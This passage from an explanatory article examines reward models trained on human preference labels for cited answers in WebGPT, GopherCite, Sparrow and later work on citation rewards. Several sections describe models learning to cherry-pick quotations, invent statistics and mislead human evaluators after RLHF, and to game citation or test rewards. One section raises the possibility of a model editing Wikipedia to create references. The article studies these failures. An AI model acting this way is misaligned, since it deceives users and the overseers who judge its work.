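| Equally good | 0.5 | 0.70 | +0.07 | Shrinks slightly |
| B better | 0 | 0.85 | +0.57 | Shrinks |

A tie is not a wasted label. Its loss is lowest when the two scores are equal, so it pulls them together.

The reward model calculates its scores from the text, so adjusting its scores for the two invented answers about stale bread also changes its scores for similar answers. If raters repeatedly reject answers with unsupported claims, the reward model can learn to score such answers lower. It can instead learn to give lower scores to answers with few citations, if those are the ones raters repeatedly reject.

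### What the reward model reads

WebGPT's reward model began as a copy of GPT-3 already trained to imitate people using the browser. Nakano and colleagues removed the final layer, which predicts the next word, and trained the rest to produce a score. The input is the question, then each numbered quotation with its page title and domain, then the answer. This is roughly what the rater sees, so the reward model could in principle detect that an answer about bread mentions a fridge when none of the quotations do.

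Nakano and colleagues tried training the reward model to predict some of the raters' detailed marks as well as the overall rating, but its accuracy on held-out comparisons did not improve significantly. This is a little surprising, because the marks show which claim made an answer lose the comparison. One possible reason is that the marks were optional on most comparisons. The team still thought the idea was promising.

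WebGPT trained its final reward models on about 16,000 comparisons and kept the other 5,500 for evaluation. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8%, while doubling the model's size raised accuracy by only about 0.4%. More labels, and probably better ones, would therefore have helped more than a bigger reward model.

GopherCite's reward model has 7 billion parameters, compared with 280 billion for the model that writes the answers. Menick and colleagues trained it on 33,242 rated pairs. Like the raters, it gets the quotation but not the full document, so it can't learn to catch a misleading quotation by comparing it with the rest of the document.

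The model also learns to predict whether raters would find each answer both plausible and supported, and its total loss is the average of the losses for the two tasks. The extra task lets the model learn when both answers in a pair are unsupported, whereas the preference label shows only which one the rater preferred.

To make GopherCite, Menick and colleagues also trained Gopher to imitate the 5,151 answers that had earned both ticks from raters, before using the reward model. If raters accept a misleading quotation, the answering model may learn to imitate it, and the reward model may learn to score it highly.

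Sparrow's raters usually chose among four replies instead of two. Glaese and colleagues extend the Bradley–Terry rule to cover this:

P(rater chooses reply i) = e^(rᵢ) / (sum of e^(rⱼ) over all the replies)

If four replies score 1, 0, 0 and −1, the rule predicts that raters will choose them about 53%, 20%, 20% and 7% of the time. With only two replies, the rule is the same as the ordinary one.

The researchers also added a "distractor" to every comparison, a random reply from elsewhere in the data, to help the reward model penalise off-topic replies. As in GopherCite, the reward model also learned to predict whether replies with evidence were plausible and supported. When raters marked all the replies as poor, training pushed the replies' scores below zero.

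Because raters compared replies with and without evidence, the score also reflects whether evidence was worth showing.

### Choosing the best of many answers

For best-of-n, GopherCite sends the question to Google Search, takes the top few results, and generates up to 64 answers, each based on one of the pages. Picking the highest-scoring answer therefore selects the page and the quotation as well as the wording. In WebGPT's best-of-64, each attempt can also search for different things and visit different websites.

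Each extra attempt helps less than the one before. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 4 answers is on average about 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 about 1.8, and the best of 64 about 2.3. Going from 16 answers to 64 takes four times as much computation but raises the average best score by little more than half a standard deviation.

Sparrow generates eight replies. Four use no evidence, and the other four each use a different search result, from two search queries. A separate reward model estimates the probability that a reply follows each of Sparrow's rules, such as the one against making threats. The system then picks the reply with the highest combined score:

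combined score = sigmoid(r − average r) × (geometric mean of the rule probabilities)

The first term is the predicted chance that raters would prefer this reply to one with an average score. A reply that scores two points above average gets 0.88 for this term. If its rule probabilities have a geometric mean of 0.9, its combined score is 0.79.

This choice also determines whether the user sees any evidence. About 90% of the time, Sparrow's decisions matched raters' views on whether a reply needed evidence. Glaese and colleagues consider this a particularly strong result because they trained the system only on choices between replies, not on when to search.

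### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting

With best-of-n, the model generates several answers every time someone asks a question. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation during training, but the trained model then needs to generate only one answer.

All three projects add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In WebGPT, it works like this:

reward = r − β × log(P_new / P_start)

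Here r is the reward model's score, and P_new and P_start are the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model assign to the same output. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, measured in nats. Menick and colleagues use the penalty to stop the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. Nakano and colleagues use it to limit overoptimisation, where the answering model raises its score in ways that raters would not reward.

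Nakano and colleagues set β to 0.02 and stopped training their largest model at about 12 nats per episode, which is one complete attempt to search the web and write an answer. The penalty at that point was about 0.02 × 12 = 0.24 points. At 12 nats, a typical output was e^12, or about 160,000, times as likely under the trained model as under the original. Over an output of 1,000 tokens, that is an increase of about 1.2% per token. By comparison, best-of-64 can move the distribution of outputs by at most ln 64 − 63/64, or about 3.2 nats.

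WebGPT receives the reward model's score only at the end of an episode, after up to 100 browsing actions, so a lucky search and a well-written paragraph can earn the same credit. The researchers found that writing the answer explained slightly more of the variation in scores than browsing did, despite involving far fewer steps. They therefore had the model write 15 more answers from the same references after each episode, which made training about twice as efficient.

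Sparrow learns from each message separately, including its search queries. The reward model scores these queries, so preference labels can influence what Sparrow searches for as well as what it writes. Glaese and colleagues also had the model generate the user's messages during training, so that it could be trained to answer follow-up questions in conversations it had partly written itself.

### How well did this work?

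These systems date from 2021 and 2022, and current models are far more capable. Their comparisons of training methods are still useful because each project used the same labels in several ways.

In 68% of comparisons, raters preferred WebGPT's best-of-64 answers to those of the version trained only to imitate people. They preferred the version trained with reinforcement learning to the imitation-only version 58% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, these are gains of about 0.75 and 0.32 points. Combining the two methods was little better than best-of-64 alone.

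Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why best-of-64 did better. It makes many more attempts at each question and can then compare what it found on different websites. The reward model had also learned mainly from answers by the imitator and from best-of-n, so its scores may have been less reliable for answers from the model trained with reinforcement learning. They also report that carefully tuning the imitator closed much of the gap they first saw between it and the reinforcement learning model. A poorly tuned baseline would have made the preference labels look more valuable than they were.

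Raters following the detailed procedure preferred best-of-64 answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, when both came with references. Nakano and colleagues take this as a sign that human feedback was essential, since a model that only imitates people would not be expected to beat them. They acknowledge that such a model still could, by making fewer random errors.

Raters also preferred WebGPT's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. WebGPT's references were removed for this comparison, so visible citations can't account for the result. But Nakano and colleagues give it less weight than the comparison with demonstrators, partly because many questions on the forum receive only a few low-effort answers.

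For GopherCite, Menick and colleagues measured how often raters judged an answer both plausible and supported, on 115 short factual questions and 121 that needed an explanation:

| Version of GopherCite | Short factual questions | Questions needing an explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Imitation, best-of-64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
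| Reinforcement learning, best-of-n | 74.8% (n = 64) | 66.9% (n = 16) |

Each figure has a 90% margin of error of six to eight points. Selection by the reward model produced the largest gains, as it did in WebGPT. Adding reinforcement learning to best-of-n seemed to help with explanations but not with short questions, though the difference on short questions is small enough to be chance. Menick and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning made the answers less varied, which left best-of-n less to choose from, and that it was trained mostly on questions that needed explanations.

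The figures of 80% and 67% may be slightly too high. For each set of questions, the researchers reported the score for whichever number of samples worked best, and the best of several noisy results tends to be partly due to luck. This may help explain why Glaese and colleagues got only 59% when they later tested the same version on questions that needed an explanation.

Raters preferred GopherCite's answers to Reddit answers only 42.9% of the time, a lower rate than WebGPT's. Menick and colleagues warn against comparing the two results, because they kept only Reddit answers that linked to a source and were neither very long nor very short, which made them harder to beat. Raters also saw GopherCite's answers with their quotations included, whereas WebGPT's references had been removed.

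When Sparrow gave evidence for a reply that needed it, the reply was plausible and supported by that evidence 78% of the time. The untrained model scored 61% when it always searched and used its first reply, and 71% when the reward model picked the best of eight replies. Again, much of the improvement came without changing the answering model. Glaese and colleagues describe the margins on these figures as 90% intervals, but they match one standard error, so the real 90% margin on the 78% is closer to five points.

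The 78% excludes replies that needed evidence but had none. Sparrow gave evidence for 84% of the replies that needed it, so about 66% of those replies (0.84 × 0.78) had evidence that raters accepted. A version trained by imitation, also with best-of-eight, gave evidence more often (91%), but raters accepted it less often (76%), so about 69% of the replies that needed evidence had evidence that raters accepted. The ranking of the two versions therefore depends on whether missing evidence counts as a failure.

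A direct comparison of Sparrow and GopherCite also shows that raters' preferences can differ from their judgements of support. On questions that needed an explanation, raters marked 54% of Sparrow's answers as both plausible and supported, compared with 59% of GopherCite's, a difference well within the margin of error. But raters preferred Sparrow's answers 63% of the time, so they must have valued something that the two yes-or-no ratings did not capture.

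### Declining to answer

A system can also use a reward model's scores to decide when not to answer. GopherCite can reply "I don't know" if its highest-scoring answer falls below a fixed threshold. A higher threshold makes it decline more questions, but the answers it still gives should be better.

When GopherCite attempted only 70% of the short factual questions, raters judged more than 90% of its answers plausible and supported, up from 80% when it attempted them all. On questions that needed an explanation, the figure rose from 67% to more than 80%. Menick and colleagues also tried choosing which questions to attempt by the probability that the answering model assigned to its own answer, but the reward model's score worked better.

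The cost is that the system withholds many good answers. If 80% of all the answers are good and 90% of the attempted ones are, then the share of good answers among the 30% it declines is:

(80 − 0.7 × 90) / 0.3 ≈ 57%

More than half of the short answers that GopherCite held back would therefore have satisfied the raters, as would about 36% of the explanations it held back. Both figures are slight overestimates, because the published results are "more than" 90% and 80%. Whether holding back answers is worthwhile depends on how much worse a bad answer is than no answer.

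A single score threshold may not work for every question. Preference labels affect only the gaps between scores for answers to the same question, so a score of 2 could mean something different for a question about bread than for one about rugby. Using one network to score all the questions probably keeps the scores roughly comparable. Training it to predict whether each answer is plausible and supported may also help, because that judgement does not depend on the other answer.

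The threshold selects answers that raters are predicted to accept, so a false answer with a convincing quotation can still pass. GopherCite's best results, which exclude the questions it declined, are higher than the 83.5% for the dataset's own answers and passages, which covers every question. People would presumably also do better if they could skip the hardest third.

### What would the same labels be worth without evidence?

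None of the three projects trained a system on labels collected the same way from raters who could not see the evidence. Their results therefore show that preference labels collected with evidence can improve a model, but not that the evidence made the labels more useful.

Some of the improvement in factual accuracy does not need preference labels. Nakano and colleagues trained GPT-3 to answer short trivia questions, with or without an answer from the version of WebGPT trained only by imitation. Accuracy was 58.7% without WebGPT's answer and 69.5% with it, so access to the web and examples of how to use it were enough for a gain of almost 11 points.

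The "plausible and supported" measure can't settle the question either. If raters never saw the quotations, their labels would do little to train a reward model to favour good ones, so the model would almost certainly do worse on this measure. It might still be just as good at picking true answers.

A proper experiment would vary only what the raters see:

1. Generate pairs of answers with references, all from the same model.
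2. Have one group of raters compare each pair with the references in view, and a similar group compare the same pairs with the references hidden. Remove the citation markers as well for the second group, but otherwise give both groups the same instructions.
3. Train a reward model on each set of labels, starting from the same network and with the same settings.
4. Generate one large pool of new answers and let each reward model pick the best of n for every question.
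5. Have fact-checkers who don't know which reward model picked an answer check its claims against sources they find themselves.

If the reward model is given the references only when the raters are, the experiment changes both what the raters see and what the reward model sees. It would be better to train two reward models on each of the two sets of labels, one with the references and one without. This would show whether evidence helps by informing the raters or by giving the reward model more information.

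The experiment should also compare the two sets of labels at equal cost. At 10 minutes each, 16,000 labels take nearly 2,700 hours. If raters are twice as fast without references, the same budget would buy 32,000 labels. Nakano and colleagues estimate that doubling the number of labels raises the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8%, so evidence would have to improve the labels enough to raise accuracy by at least that much to justify its cost.

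The effect could be hard to detect. Suppose that hiding the references lowered agreement from 73% to 62.5%, purely through independent errors. Each label would then carry a little over half as much information. If this were equivalent to losing the same share of the labels, the reward model would become about 1.6 percentage points less accurate. Detecting that drop would take roughly 5,500 test comparisons or more, since 5,500 give a standard error of about 0.6 points, assuming accuracy near 70%.

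A reward model can also learn errors that raters share and still predict other raters' choices well, so the final step uses fact-checkers instead of more preference labels.

Recent work has tested only parts of this. Jain and colleagues' 2025 comparison of raters with and without quotations comes close to testing the second step, but it measured verdicts on single sentences, not the quality of a model trained on preference labels. Hou and colleagues' 2026 analysis can't test that step either, because every answer in it had citations.

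A cheaper version could start from WebGPT's published data. Nakano and colleagues released 19,578 comparisons with the questions, quotations, answers and ratings, so half of the labels already exist. Researchers could ask new raters to judge a few thousand of the same pairs with the quotations hidden. The new raters would also need to judge some pairs with the quotations visible, since they may differ from WebGPT's contractors in skill, training and background knowledge.

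## What does training do to the evidence the model offers?

Training on preference labels changes a model's evidence as well as its answers. WebGPT's reward model scores the quotations along with the answer, so the answering model can score higher by choosing different quotations. The reward model learns which selections convinced raters who could not see what the model had left out. Optimisation then makes such selections more common, even when they misrepresent the wider evidence.

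Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that their own procedure creates this incentive to cherry-pick, and they expect the problem to get worse as models become more capable and questions become harder or more subjective.

### How a one-sided quotation can win

Suppose ten trials have tested whether weighted blankets help people fall asleep, and only three found that they do. (The trials and percentages are invented.) A model writes two answers:

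- Answer A: "Yes. In a trial of 120 adults, people with weighted blankets fell asleep 15 minutes sooner." It comes with a quotation from that trial.
- Answer B: "Probably not. One trial found that people fell asleep sooner, but most trials found no difference." It comes with quotations from the same trial and from one that found no difference.

B is the better summary, but neither page counts the trials, so nothing on the screen supports the word "most". A GopherCite rater who thinks the quotation establishes A would have to prefer A. WebGPT's raters have more discretion, and some will object that one trial doesn't justify a plain "yes". If 65% of them still choose A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62 points in A's favour.

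Suppose that 20% of the model's answers to this question resemble A, the rest resemble B, and nothing else affects their scores. Best-of-n picks a one-sided answer whenever the sample contains at least one, which happens 59% of the time with four answers and 97% with 16.

Reinforcement learning has the same effect. If the model switches entirely to answers like A, its average score rises by about 0.50 points. The penalty for drifting from the starting model can stop the model from producing nonsense, but it barely discourages a change this small. The switch moves the model ln(1/0.2), or about 1.6 nats, so with WebGPT's β of 0.02 the penalty is only about 0.03 points.

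A 65% majority among raters can therefore produce a model that gives the one-sided answer nearly every time. This can happen even if the raters are careful, and collecting more labels of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.62 difference in reward. Real answers also differ in clarity, length and many other ways, which would weaken the effect. The most convincing evidence often favours the true answer, as Perez and colleagues found with exam questions. The incentive is most harmful when a good quotation supports a false or oversimplified answer and correcting it takes several sources.

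### The early sign in WebGPT

Nakano and colleagues say WebGPT shows early signs of cherry-picking, because it usually accepts the assumptions built into a question and seems to be influenced by the question's stance. Someone who asks why a treatment works may get references that explain its benefits, even if the treatment doesn't work. This could strengthen users' existing beliefs.

In one TruthfulQA example, which the researchers selected to show a failure, the question was whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed. WebGPT answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. GPT-3, with a prompt that encouraged caution, replied that it had no comment.

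These observations don't show that preference labels caused the problem. WebGPT inherits GPT-3's biases and also learned from people's searches. A question with a false premise tends to produce a search query with the same premise, which in turn tends to return pages that share it. To separate these causes, researchers would have to compare the references the model chooses before and after optimisation.

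A more capable system might create its own evidence. Nakano and colleagues point out that a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to produce a reliable-looking reference, and that reinforcement learning would probably make this more likely if the model once did it by chance. WebGPT could not do this because it could only send search queries and follow existing links.

### Are people easier to mislead after training?

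In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared how well people judged a model's answers before and after the model was trained. In one task, the model chose between two possible answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs.

For the questions, the researchers trained the model against two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare replies from two models. For the programming task, the model was rewarded if its program passed the two easiest tests. This reward imitated people in a pilot study, who mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

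Thirty-five freelancers then judged the answers, and ten students judged the programs. Neither group knew which version of the model had produced what they were judging. The freelancers had the passage but only three minutes. At 250 words a minute, they could have read about a fifth of it, so they depended heavily on the model's quotations. The students had ten minutes and could run the programs.

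| Training signal | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two easiest program tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training raised the share of outputs that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but barely raised the share that were correct. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance after training. They did not seem to be trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes with both versions. When Wen and colleagues trained models on whether the output was correct, the wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was responsible, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

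The trained model's evidence was also more persuasive. Both versions invented evidence, but the earlier version's was sometimes irrelevant or made no sense. In one case, the trained model made up economic statistics to support a wrong answer about open-access journals, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. GopherCite's exact-quotation rule would have blocked the invented statistics, but not the cherry-picked fragments that Wen and colleagues also found, because those were genuine. The fragments were hard to catch even for evaluators who checked the passage.

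### Did the set-up produce the result?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the model rarely had enough information to answer correctly. During training it received only about the first 480 tokens of each passage, which GPT-4o judged too little to settle the question in 86–88% of cases. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could reward an argument only for how it sounded. In reruns, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

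They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the whole passage available to both models. They also switched to a newer model that could read that much text, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

This is a serious criticism, but the shortened passages can't be the whole explanation for the original pattern. In a rerun, Chandna and colleagues restored the shortened passages and kept their other changes, and accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The rerun covered only one of the three settings and had no human evaluators, so we don't know whether the more accurate model's remaining errors would be easier to spot.

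Before the original training, about 48% of the answers were wrong and people accepted 46.7% of those, so by a rough calculation about 22% of all answers were both wrong and accepted. If training raised accuracy to 72% but people then accepted 70.2% of the wrong answers, about 20% of all answers would still be both wrong and accepted. People who rely on their own judgement would lose most of the benefit of the extra accuracy.

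Wen and colleagues told their critics that the reward models' flaws were part of the design, because real evaluators also work with limited information. Chandna and colleagues reply that the paper doesn't mention these limits, and they regard them as bugs. The critics have the better case for questions about a single story, because a developer can give the reward model the whole story. But no complete text exists for questions about the world. GopherCite's reward model is given a quotation without the rest of its document or the other documents that might contradict it. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about how often ordinary RLHF misleads people, but a useful warning about reward models that are given only one side's evidence.

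### Giving support its own score

Later projects try to improve the signal by scoring support and usefulness separately, usually with a language model as the judge. *RAG-Reward* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) applied this to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant text and a model writes an answer from it. OpenAI's o3-mini compared pairs of answers on four points: unsupported content, comprehensiveness, conciseness and, for web questions, references to the sources. It gave more weight to the first two and chose an overall winner. The researchers used 35,000 of these choices to train a reward model.

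In *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025) built preference pairs from an existing set of questions with reference answers. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged whether each new answer was relevant and whether the retrieved text supported it. The preferred answer had to pass both tests, and the rejected one had to fail at least one. For questions that the retrieved text could not answer, the preferred answer stated this.

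Research agents, which search many times before they answer, can earn rewards for their citations directly. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, trained agents on puzzle-like questions with known answers. A language model first splits each question into single facts. The agent gets credit for a fact if it names the people or things involved, cites pages that support the fact, and connects it to the final answer. The total reward for an attempt is:

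reward = 0.7 × correct + 0.3 × correct × citation score

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, and the citation score is relative to the best attempt at the same question. A correct answer with half the best citation score gets 0.85, while a wrong answer gets 0 however good its citations are.

The researchers also tried giving credit for citations when the answer was wrong, which made the smaller agent less accurate. Its score on BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts, fell from 17.5% to 13.3%, and its score on the Chinese version fell from 24.7% to 14.0%. When few attempts at a question succeed, a well-cited wrong answer can get a higher reward than the average attempt, so training reinforces it.

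Long research reports have no single known answer, so their developers can't use this safeguard. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, add the parts together instead:

reward = 0.5 × content + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × searching

A language model scores the report's content by checking it against about seven criteria. Because the scores are added together, strength in one part can make up for weakness in another. For example, a report that loses half of its citation score loses 0.1 points, which it can recover by raising its content score by 0.2.

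On a test of scientific questions, citation precision (roughly, the share of citations that support their claims) rose from 83.9% to 91.5% during reinforcement learning. Citation recall (roughly, the share of claims with adequate citations) rose from 61.4% to 72.2%. The agent improved on what the citation reward measures, although the other rewards may have contributed to the gains.

### How much do the automatic judges depend on people?

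None of these four methods needs a human preference label for each training example. People still supply some of the reference answers, decide what counts as a good answer, and provide some of the checks on the judges.

| Method | Source of the training signal | Main check on it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang, Song and colleagues | o3-mini's choices | Human judgements of 300 pairs | 81% agreement |
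| Coman and colleagues | Reference answers and DeepSeek-V3's verdicts | Benchmark of 2,000 comparisons, partly labelled by people | 75.2% accuracy |
| Zhang, Lv and colleagues | Known answers and DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts | Manual review of 164 verdicts on support | 95.1% accuracy |
| Zhu and colleagues | A language model's scores on criteria written by other models | 750 reports paired with versions containing false facts | True version scored higher in 93.9% of pairs |

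These percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The 81% for *RAG-Reward* comes from annotators who applied the same criteria as o3-mini. It shows that people and the model apply the criteria similarly, but not that the preferred answers are true. The criteria require the judge to favor the retrieved text when it conflicts with the model's internal knowledge, so an answer that corrects a false source can lose.

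*RAG-Reward* also reports that when researchers showed o3-mini its earlier choices and asked whether it still agreed, it did in 97.3% of cases. This test makes consistency much easier than a fresh comparison would.

The 95.1% for *Chaining the Evidence* comes from only ten attempts, all by an agent before reinforcement learning. Training can teach an agent to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts, so the judge may be less accurate on later attempts. Zhang, Lv and colleagues guard against some of this. They count at most 20 cited pages, so an agent can't gain by citing everything it finds. They also require each fact to connect to the answer. Without this requirement, the smaller agent's BrowseComp score fell to 15.1%, because it learned to earn credit for facts unrelated to its answer.

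*DEEPRUBRIC* changed three to five names, dates or other details in each report and checked whether the score fell. This test doesn't involve human verdicts, so a judge could pass it and still disagree with experts about which of two unaltered reports is better. Replacing human raters with a language model also introduces the model's own biases about citations.

### Unsupported claims and missing evidence

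Checking whether each citation supports its claim would not have caught the cherry-picking in the weighted blanket example. Answer A would pass because its quotation is genuine and on topic, while B would lose marks for the word "most". Rewarding a model only for citations that support its claims could therefore strengthen the incentive to cherry-pick. To notice an omission, a judge has to compare the answer with evidence beyond what it cites.

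In *RAG-Reward*, the judge can compare the answer with all the retrieved text. If that text includes the trials that found no benefit, A should lose points for comprehensiveness. But the judge can't detect the omission if the search missed those trials, or if the query was worded so that only favourable ones came back.

*RAGferee*'s results suggest that even omissions from the retrieved text are hard to detect. This table compares its best reward model with the strongest earlier model that also scores answers separately. Random guessing would score 50%.

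| Choosing the answer that ... | Earlier model | *RAGferee* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| admits that the text contains no answer | 23.2% | 81.6% |
| is faithful to the text (questions) | 76.8% | 87.2% |
| is more complete (questions) | 64.4% | 65.6% |
| is more complete (summaries) | 69.7% | 65.3% |

The large gain in the first row is valuable because a model that can score well by admitting ignorance has less incentive to overstate what a weak quotation supports. It is unsurprising that completeness did not improve, since the training pairs contrasted relevant, faithful answers with irrelevant or unfaithful ones, not complete answers with selective ones. When Coman and colleagues trained the same model without the retrieved text, its overall accuracy fell from about 75% to 57%. Like the criticism of Wen and colleagues' experiment, this shows how much a reward model depends on having the source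 material.

*Chaining the Evidence* detects a different kind of omission, in which an agent skips part of the question. On questions that averaged about ten facts each, the larger agent supported an average of 6.2 facts before reinforcement learning, 5.3 after training that rewarded only correct answers, and 6.6 after training with the citation reward. Rewarding only correct answers apparently led the agent to take shortcuts. But the method checks only for evidence that fits the answer, not for evidence against it.

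*DEEPRUBRIC* comes closest to checking for balance, because it sets out what a report should cover before the agent writes it. A language model splits a topic into smaller questions, finds documents for each one, and repeats the process up to three levels deep. Models then use the results to write the research question and the criteria. If one of the smaller questions covered the trials in which weighted blankets made no difference, a report that left them out could lose points even if all its citations were accurate.

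This works only if the model searches for contrary results and finds them in its collection of Wikipedia articles and scientific papers. A model assigned to argue the opposite side should be more likely to search for them. The published test also changes facts without removing any, so it doesn't show how often the criteria detect an omission. Zhu and colleagues could test that with the same 750 reports by deleting the least favourable evidence from each and checking whether the score falls.
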